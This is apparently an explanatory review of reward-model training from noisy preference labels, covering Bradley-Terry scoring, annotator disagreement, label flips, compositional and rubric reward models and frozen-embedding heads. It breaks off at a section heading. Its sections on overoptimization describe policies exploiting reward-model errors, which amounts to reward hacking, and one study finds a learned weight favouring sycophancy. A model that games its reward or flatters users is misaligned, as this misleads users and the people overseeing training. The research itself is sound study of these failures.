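# Reward-Model Ensembles, Small Reward Models and Noisy Preference Labels

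## How preference labels go wrong and how reward models overfit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use reward models to further train a language model toward the responses that score highest. The reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, so some labels mark the worse response as better, and a large reward model can fit these wrong labels as closely as the right ones. Researchers have tried to limit the effect of wrong labels by training only a small part of the reward model, or by training several reward models and combining their scores in an ensemble.

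### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models, using a recipe that much later work has kept. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking supplied one comparison for every pair of responses. For the reward model, the team took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number.

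The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero between the two scores gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the network to lower the log loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons.

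Suppose that A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.27, which is the probability the model gave to the other outcome. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73. In this example, a label that contradicts the model therefore has nearly three times the effect of one that agrees with it. This is useful when the model is wrong but a problem when the label is wrong. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels with a loss of the same form and no separate reward model.

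### How often annotators agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. They cite 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier summarization project. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60–75% as the typical range, citing three earlier studies. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, human agreement averaged 67.0% over eleven kinds of task and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, although all the annotators had university degrees and near-perfect approval records. Careful recruitment evidently does not eliminate disagreement. Disagreement also limits how accurate we can expect a reward model to be. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their training labelers' choices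 72.4% of the time, about as often as one labeler agrees with another.

Even under the simplest assumptions, 72.6% agreement between annotators implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27.4%. These assumptions are that every comparison has a correct answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability ε, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and this equals 72.6% when ε is about 16%. A flip rate of 25%, which Coste and colleagues used in one experiment to simulate human disagreement, implies agreement of only 62.5%, near the bottom of their own range.

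The more serious problem is that many comparisons have no correct answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets and found that, leaving aside ties and slight preferences, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these cases by cause. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift; one response runs to 356 words and the other to 53, and people differ over which they would rather read. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% and 24%. (A case can have several causes.) These shares are rough, because the three authors who sorted the cases agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ just under 0.6. But a few percentage points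 either way would not change the main finding that most of the disagreement comes from taste or unclear prompts.

Ordinary training does not account for disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on both datasets, and the models gave the responses in disputed pairs scores about as far apart as those in pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not fix the problem. A majority label on a disputed pair is hardly an error, but the resulting confident score misrepresents people's divided opinions.

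### Four kinds of noise

The literature uses "noise" for at least four things, and they respond quite differently to the remedies.

Random flips are label errors that occur independently of a comparison's content, as when an annotator presses the wrong key. Many experiments use them, partly because they are easy to create. The standard procedure, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), is to pick a fixed share of the pairs uniformly at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses in each.

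Other flips are more likely on close pairs. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, annotators will pick the worse one almost half the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, scored pairs of responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and drew labels at random from the formula; 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favoured the lower-scored response. Such reversals carry information, because the model learns the size of the quality gap from how often they occur. Recent theoretical work has begun to treat them separately. For instance, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) distinguishes uniform mislabelling from errors that cluster near the decision boundary.

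Patterned errors depend on a feature of the responses. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024, *WARM*) note that labelers often resort to simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. More labels from the same annotators do not help, because they repeat these errors and increase the model's confidence in them.

Finally, sampling variance is how much the reward model would change if it were trained on a different sample of comparisons. It arises because the dataset is limited, and it exists even when every label is correct. Random flips and close-pair flips increase it.

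In a real dataset, it is hard to tell mistaken labels from differences in taste. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, and the flags don't distinguish a difference in taste from an accidental click. The variation between datasets probably reflects how predictable the annotators' choices are at least as much as how many of them are wrong.

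### What random flips do to a flexible model

Let p be the probability that annotators prefer A when no flips occur. With random flips at rate ε, a label favours A either because the annotator preferred A and no flip struck, or because the annotator preferred B and one did. The observed preference rate becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A reward model that has unlimited data and is flexible enough to match every observed rate will reproduce p′ instead of p. (Liang and colleagues prove the same formula for DPO.) If p = 0.8 and ε = 0.25, the observed rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The score gap for a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62.

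| True rate p | Observed rate p′ at ε = 0.25 | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | 2.94 | 0.97 |

The flips shrink strong preferences the most, and even a unanimous preference could not produce a gap above 1.10. But they don't change the order of the two responses if ε is below one half, because p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), which keeps p′ on the same side of one half as p. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the response with the top score, depends only on the order, so with unlimited data random flips would do it little harm.

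The measurements partly agree with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on clean HelpSteer2 labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. With half the labels replaced by arbitrary ones, it scored 0.757. If the arbitrary labels were equally likely to favor either response, about a quarter of all labels in that run were wrong. The moderate drop comes from something the formula for p′ does not cover.

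Reward models overfit noisy labels because the dataset is finite. A flip rate of 25% halves the distance between the observed preference rate and one half, so establishing which response is better takes at least four times as many comparisons. Preference datasets seldom have even two labels per pair. A single label records a win or a loss rather than a rate such as 0.65, so a model with enough free parameters can keep lowering its log loss by widening the reward gap between the two responses without limit, in whichever direction the label points.

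*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a reward model can overfit a single label, using an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the single comparison comes out reversed with probability 0.27, even if the annotator is careful. When it does, the log loss is lowest when the third option scores infinitely far above the first, and a policy that trusts the scores will choose the third option every time and earn a reward of 0. A flip rate does not describe this failure, which comes from fitting one label as if it were certain.

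Large reward models also show signs of overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues report that their model overfit in a single pass when they shuffled all the comparisons together, because a response that a labeler had ranked among nine appeared in eight separate comparisons. To prevent this, they treated all the comparisons for a prompt as one training example. Zhu and colleagues instead gradually replace the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that a pair with few comparisons ends up with a modest reward gap.

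### What optimization does to a small scoring error

An error of this kind would matter less if developers used a reward model only to grade a fixed set of responses. They use it to find new ones. The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses from the language model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The alternative is to train the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO for this, and they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

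reward = r(response) − β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

Here π is the response's probability under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

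If the policy moves far enough, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this systematically. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

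The gold score rose and then fell. The best-of-n curves followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. A curve of this shape peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

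The labels in this experiment contained no flips. Overoptimization requires only a gap between the learned score and the gold score. Noisy labels widen that gap, but limited data and limited model size are enough to create it even when the labels are clean.

Gao and colleagues explain part of the effect with a simple model in which the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise, so choosing the highest-scoring response selects for both quality and noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of any apparent gain is real. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will seem 2.8 standard deviations better than average but will actually be 2.2 better. Under these assumptions, more search never reduces true quality, so the model cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the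 training data, for which the scores no longer track quality.

Average accuracy is a poor guide here because it can hide rare but large errors. If a reward model rates one bad response in 10,000 absurdly high and judges all the others well, a test on a thousand pairs would probably miss the error. But best-of-10,000 sampling would draw such a response on about 63% of prompts and return it each time.

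More data reduces these problems, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most one can learn from the labels is which of those 2M is best, and the best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Their increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. In their theory, the gain grows at the same rate with noisy labels, but the proof allows each response to be compared with many others and scores it by its share of wins, so one reversed label barely changes its score. A network that fits each label separately has no such guarantee.

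One defence against overfitting is to train few parameters, so that the reward model lacks the capacity to fit each wrong label individually. The other is to combine several reward models in an ensemble, so that errors specific to one model have less effect on the final score.

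## A preference model with fourteen fitted coefficients

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, trained reward models with only 14 parameters. A language model rates each response on 13 qualities, such as factuality and readability, and the response's length is the fourteenth feature. The preference labels determine only how much weight each feature gets. Since every comparison shares these weights, the model can't fit one wrong label without also changing its predictions for other comparisons.

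### From ratings to a score

Go and colleagues prompted a language model separately for a score from 1 to 10 on each quality. The qualities are helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, detail, freedom from bias, attention to individual preferences, attention to context, avoidance of repetition, and avoidance of excessive length. They tried both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as raters. They rescaled the scores for each quality to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data.

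If r₁ to r₁₄ are a response's features and λ₁ to λ₁₄ the weights, then

score(A) = λ₁r₁(A) + … + λ₁₄r₁₄(A)

These scores enter the Bradley-Terry formula as usual, so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences. Go and colleagues also penalized large weights and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

One example in the paper is a request for some history of the Mona Lisa. Response A places the painting in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Response B credits a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" working in the late 18th century. The table gives five of GPT-3.5's rescaled ratings and the weight fitted to each.

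| Feature | A | B | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.264 |
| Attention to context | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.043 | 0.122 |
| Readability | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Detail | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0.235 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.76. If the two responses are equal on the other nine features, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.68.

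If the annotator clicked the wrong button and the label favours B, a large network could learn to give a high score to this particular reply about the Mona Lisa. The 14-weight model can't single out one reply. A's ratings are at least as high as B's on all five features, so the model could reverse its prediction only by making some of the weights negative, which would spoil its predictions on thousands of other pairs.

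This rigidity also prevents the model from correcting the rater's errors. GPT-3.5 rated response B above average for factuality, although the response gets both the painter and the century wrong. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the factuality weight applies equally to every response. A policy that learned to write confident falsehoods of this kind would be rewarded for them.

None of the 13 ratings can exceed 10, which gives some protection against extreme scores, but length has no upper limit. Length has a positive weight of 0.101, while the rating for avoiding excessive length has a weight of only 0.016.

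Go and colleagues present the weights as a guide to what drives the model's decisions and say that their order is generally consistent between the two raters, which seems to overstate the agreement. Attention to context has the largest weight with Flan-T5-XL as rater (0.420) but ranks tenth with GPT-3.5 (0.043). Readability has a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5-XL. Most of the features are positively correlated, so the regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on the total. The two raters may also score different qualities under the same feature name.

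### Two models trained on different comparisons

Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on disjoint sets of 10,000 comparisons to measure sampling variance. They did this for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and for SHP, a dataset of replies written by people on Reddit. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-Large, generated up to 256 responses to each of 100 new prompts. For each n, the first reward model in each pair selected the best of n responses, and both models scored that response.

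If the first model scores a response highly because of patterns that run through the whole dataset, the second model will score it highly too. But the second model won't share quirks that come from the first model's own 10,000 comparisons. Searching through more responses turns up more high scores caused by these quirks, so the gap between the two scores grows with n.

For comparison, Go and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL itself as a conventional reward model on the same data. The gap between the two conventional models was much wider than that between the two compositional ones. This held up to n = 256 with Flan-T5-XL as the rater; they tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because of the cost. In another experiment on HH-RLHF, they varied the training sets from 100 to 10,000 comparisons. Compositional models trained on more than about 500 comparisons agreed closely, while the conventional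 models agreed poorly, especially when data were scarce.

Go and colleagues conclude that the small number of coefficients makes the model robust "to noise in data sampling". The experiment supports this for sampling variance, but they flipped no labels, so it doesn't directly test robustness to label errors. It also can't detect errors that both models share. If annotators throughout the dataset favoured long answers, both models would learn the same bias and no gap would appear, just as none would appear with a reward model that only counted words.

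### Agreement with a gold model, and win rates

A second experiment followed the method of Gao and colleagues, with an existing reward model in place of human judgement. Go and colleagues used two such gold models, one for each dataset. Both were versions of DeBERTa, a text-encoding network, fine-tuned on larger and more varied data. The first two columns of results below give the rank correlation between the average learned score and the average gold score as n grows.

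| Reward model | Gold correlation, HH-RLHF | Gold correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as rater | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as rater | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The correlation of 0.057 on SHP means that harder selection with the conventional model raised that model's score but had almost no consistent effect on the gold score. The compositional models did far better, though under fairly mild optimization. The KL divergence is about 4.5 for best-of-256 and 1.8 for best-of-16, whereas Gao and colleagues went as far as 10. The labels in this experiment again contained no flips.

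For the win rates, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model with Flan-T5-XL as rater beat the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, its lead of 0.016 is smaller than the standard error of either win rate. The GPT-3.5 results come from a single run.

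The DeBERTa models had win rates of 0.829 on HH-RLHF and 0.619 on SHP, close to those of the compositional model with GPT-3.5. So a conventional reward model can do about as well when it has enough data, and using only 14 weights may help mostly on small datasets.

### Why few weights reduce sampling variance

Statistical theory predicts this dependence on the amount of data. Suppose the model is well specified, meaning that the true preference probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly for some set of k weights. We estimate the weights by maximum likelihood from n independent comparisons. The excess log loss is the log loss of the estimated weights on new comparisons minus that of the true weights. Its average is about k/(2n) when n is large, as Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) explain in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*.

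The formula follows from the shape of the expected loss, which is like a bowl near the true weights. An error of size e along one axis of the bowl raises the expected loss by ½he², where h is the curvature along that axis. For a well-specified model, h also equals the information that each comparison carries about the weights in that direction, so the estimate has variance 1/(nh). The average increase in loss along one axis is therefore ½h × 1/(nh) = 1/(2n). This doesn't depend on the curvature, so the total over k axes is k/(2n). An irrelevant feature therefore adds as much sampling error as a useful one.

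With n = 10,000 comparisons, the excess loss is 0.0007 for 14 weights. It is 0.10 for the 2,048 weights that a linear head on a 2,048-number embedding would have. A model that is right on 69% of pairs and always reports 69% confidence has a log loss of 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing, so an excess loss of 0.10 would more than cancel that improvement. Reducing the excess loss for 2,048 weights to 0.0007 would take almost 1.5 million comparisons.

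Flipping labels at random with probability ε makes each comparison less informative, because it multiplies the observed preference rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. For a pair of nearly equal quality, the variance of the labels barely changes, since each label is still close to a fair coin toss. The number of labels needed to detect a slight preference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each noisy label carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, or a quarter as much at ε = 0.25.

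The loss is greater on clear pairs. The exact factor is

(1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′))

where p is the true preference rate and p′ the observed one. When p = 0.95 and ε = 0.25, it takes about 17 noisy labels to replace one clean label. Clean labels on such a pair nearly always agree, and the flips introduce most of the scatter.

Correcting for the flips does not recover this information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that divides by 1 − 2ε. When the flip rate is known, this undoes the shrinkage of the reward gaps, but it enlarges the sampling error by the same proportion. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. At those rates, we would need 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels on close pairs as we would without flips.

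If most pairs are close, 10,000 comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. After correction for shrinkage, the excess loss would rise to 0.0028 for 14 weights and 0.41 for 2,048. Go's compositional models already agreed well when trained on little more than 500 comparisons, so they should tolerate random flips quite easily. This is a prediction from the formula, which Go and colleagues did not test.

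### Where the formula stops applying

People's preferences surely aren't an exact linear function of 14 ratings. When a model is misspecified, Mourtada and Gaïffas replace k with an effective dimension that depends on the data and can be arbitrarily large. The excess loss also measures only how much worse the fitted weights are than the best weights for the same features. Anything the features miss adds error that more comparisons won't remove.

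The formula also requires many more comparisons than weights. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) point out in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that the classical result assumes the number of weights and the strength of the signal stay fixed as n grows. With too many weights, or with preferences that are too predictable, the data can become linearly separable, meaning some set of weights orders every training pair correctly. Scaling up those weights then always lowers the training loss, so no finite best estimate exists. Zhu and colleagues' three-option example fails in a similar way.

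We can't use the formula k/(2n) to predict how badly the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL should have performed. Putting in 3 billion parameters and 10,000 comparisons gives an excess loss of 150,000, which is absurd. Pretraining, early stopping and the small size of the updates all restrict what such a network learns in fine-tuning. Likewise, a penalty on large weights makes the excess loss from fitting 2,048 weights smaller than the formula suggests. The formula also gives an average over comparisons like those in the training data, whereas best-of-n selects unusual responses.

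### Few weights or good features?

The low sampling variance doesn't by itself explain why the compositional models chose better responses. Fourteen weights on useless features, such as the counts of fourteen different letters, would also have an excess loss of 0.0007. Perhaps the compositional models did better because a capable language model had already turned each response into a few informative numbers.

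Go and colleagues provide good evidence for this in an appendix. They ranked responses using Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness rating alone and got a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF. With one feature, only the sign of the weight affects the ranking, so the preference labels contribute at most that sign. The full set of 14 features reached 0.742, while fine-tuning the same network on the labels reached 0.588. The single rating therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the compositional model's advantage. This share is rough because each win rate has a standard error of about 0.03, but it leaves little of the advantage to attribute to the other 13 weights. Go and colleagues suggest that the preference dataset was too small for the conventional model, whereas the rater had the benefit of all its pretraining.

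They also varied the size of the rater from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping the features and the 10,000 comparisons the same. The win rate rose steadily with the rater's size. The number of fitted weights can't explain the increase, because it stayed the same.

These results concern the quality of the chosen responses. The small number of weights is the natural explanation for a separate result, the agreement between models trained on different data. A reward model that uses one rating with a fixed weight would show no gap between the two training sets, even if the rating were poor.

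The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to vary the number of weights while using the same rater. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Dataset Featurization*. They used a program to find features, asked GPT-4 to rate responses on them, and fitted weights to the top 5, 14 or 50.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, SHP |
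|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go's 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Automatic, top 5 | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Automatic, top 14 | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Automatic, top 50 | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

More features made the models more accurate on both datasets, but on SHP the win rate fell from 68.5% with 14 features to 55% with 50. The 5-feature model was the most consistent in the test with two training sets. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the larger models overfit noise in SHP's labels. That would fit the argument for few weights, but the drop is larger than the argument predicts. If they trained on about as many comparisons as Go did, 50 weights would add only 0.0025 in excess loss. The later features may be worse ones to optimize, and since the win rates have no standard errors, part of the drop could be chance.

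Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, also found that accurate predictions depend more on good ratings than on how the ratings are combined. They combined scores from ten language-model judges, each with its own rubric, to predict ratings by simulated people. A model with a separate fitted curve for each judge explained 57.5% of the variance, while simple linear regression, which didn't learn a separate weight for each judge, explained 54.4%.

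### Rubric-based reward models and flipped labels

Go, Bravansky and Sprejer did not flip any preference labels, but Sprejer and colleagues corrupted their training data in other ways. The share of variance explained stayed above 50% when they added random noise to 30% of the ratings, but fell below 40% when they squeezed half the ratings from a 0–10 scale into 2–8. These results don't carry over to preference labels, because squeezing a person's ratings does not change which of two responses that person rates higher.

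Experiments with random flips have mostly used larger models. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares a language model trained to judge responses using rubrics with a conventional Bradley-Terry model. With half of the labels flipped, the conventional model fell to chance, while the rubric-based model's performance declined far less. But at ε = 0.5 the factor (1 − 2ε)² is zero and the labels carry no information, so a model that learns only from the labels should perform at chance. Any better performance must come from pretraining or the rubrics.

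Pretraining may also explain a result that seems to contradict the case for small models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters. Halving the gap for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion, took 33%. The networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a smaller network isn't necessarily safer. The k/(2n) argument concerns the number of weights fitted to the labels, not the size of the network that supplies the features.

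Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, flipped labels for a model with few fitted weights, though not at random. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, kept the 89 that were useful in their experiments, and fitted one weight to each using 800 rankings of responses. The model still has many weights for the amount of data. With 89 weights and 800 rankings, k/(2n) is 0.056 per ranking, about 80 times the value for Go's model.

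Some of the rankings concerned job recommendations, in which a language model chose between an occupation held mostly by women and one held mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues took each label that went against the gender stereotype and reversed it with probability q. At q = 1 every label followed the stereotype, which required reversing 42% to 48% of the labels. They fitted the rubric model and five neural reward models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and used each to select responses for fine-tuning a language model. As q rose, the language models trained with neural reward models made many more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations. With the rubric model, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little.

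Gaebler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of features. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender but none for which gender benefits, so the model cannot directly represent a preference for the stereotype. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) had earlier reported smaller disparities between groups when models for decisions such as hiring and admissions used rubric features. The rubric model also had an easier task in the reward-model experiment. Three-quarters of its 800 rankings were about other subjects and contained no flips, while the neural models' fine-tuning data were all job recommendations.

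Other designs might be more vulnerable to flipped labels. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a model that fits weights over a bank of rubrics and repeatedly searches for difficult pairs to train on. Random flips could do more damage there than in plain logistic regression, because pairs with reversed labels would tend to look difficult. Errors can also enter through the ratings. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) simulates these errors by flipping a judge's verdicts on individual criteria. Having few weights does little to limit them when the model scores a new response, because they pass directly into the score.

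A model with few weights can still learn a bias that its features represent. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted their model to rankings that the language model Gemma had made using the constitution, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Because the model was small, the researchers could see the unwanted weight and change it. Language models trained with a penalty on sycophancy were much less influenced by whether the user claimed to like or dislike the text under review.

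## Small reward models on frozen embeddings

Go's compositional models need someone to choose the 13 qualities and a language model to rate every response on each of them. Taking the features from inside a language model takes less work. A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it uses to predict the next word. Researchers can freeze this part of the network, the backbone, and train only a small head that turns the embedding into a score. As in Go's design, wrong preference labels can't change the features. But an embedding contains thousands of numbers, and nobody chose them with human preferences in mind.

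### Two kinds of head

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used Gemma-2B, an open language model with about 2 billion parameters, to turn each prompt and response into 2,048 numbers. They trained two kinds of head on these numbers. One is a three-layer neural network with just under 0.6 million weights. The other is LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

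The neural network can learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. Trees are harder to train this way, because the formula applies the same scoring function to two responses and takes the difference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) had already avoided this problem in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by splitting each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and training an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They estimate a response's chances of beating a random response, not the particular one it was compared with. That is enough for best-of-n, which needs only the order of the responses.

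With 10,000 comparisons, LightGBM trained in 8 seconds and the neural network in 28 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU. The small models save even more time in evaluation. Picking the best of 500 responses to each of 12,000 prompts takes 6 million passes through a conventional reward model, or more than 100 hours for one of Gemma-2B's size. With stored embeddings, the small models can score a million responses in about a minute. This makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times and see how much the results vary.

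These heads are small only in comparison with a language model. With 10,000 comparisons, the neural network has 59 weights per comparison. With 500 comparisons, even a linear head with 2,048 inputs could fit every label, right or wrong, as long as the embedding differences are linearly independent. So freezing the backbone does not by itself prevent a head from memorizing wrong labels.

### How the experiments simulated errors

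Sun and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless parts of HH-RLHF, with 40,000 prompts each. Language models wrote ten responses to every prompt, and an existing reward model acted as both the annotator and the measure of true quality. To simulate errors, they made the annotator less reliable when two responses had similar scores. Sun, Shen and Ton give the rule as

P(correct label) = σ(β × |gap between the true scores|)

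where β is the annotator's skill. At β = 0 every label is a coin toss, and as β grows the annotator makes fewer mistakes.

Which pairs the annotator mislabels depends heavily on β. If the true scores are normally distributed, almost all the errors at an average error rate of 5% fall on pairs less than one standard deviation apart. At 45%, the annotator picks the worse response 37% of the time even when the two are three standard deviations apart, a wider gap than in about 97% of random pairs. The low-quality labels in these experiments are therefore close to random even when one response is clearly better.

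This rule is the Bradley-Terry formula with every true score multiplied by β. Lowering β shrinks the reward gaps, but the labels still follow the statistical model that the neural network fits. The experiments therefore test how well a reward model learns despite sampling variance, not despite patterned errors or random label flips.

### Comparison with fine-tuned language models

Sun and colleagues compared the heads with two fine-tuned language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. They set the error rate at about 45, 40, 30 or 5% and varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 responses and checked the true score of its choice.

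The small heads beat GPT-2 in every setting. They matched or beat Gemma-2B when the labels were poor or few, and their results varied much less from run to run. They kept up with Gemma-2B throughout on the Harmless data, but on the Helpful data Gemma-2B improved more as the labels became cleaner and more plentiful, and it overtook them.

The win over GPT-2 is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because the heads used embeddings from Gemma-2B, a larger and newer model. The comparison with fine-tuned Gemma-2B is more informative, since both methods start from the same pretrained network. But Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA, which trains small corrections to frozen weight matrices, so the experiment doesn't show how the heads compare with full fine-tuning.

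The difference between the two datasets probably reflects what Gemma-2B's embeddings already contain. A refusal or a dangerous instruction changes the topic and tone of a response, and a network trained to predict text has to represent both. Helpfulness may depend on whether one step in a long answer is correct, which affects the embeddings less.

### The loss function matters too

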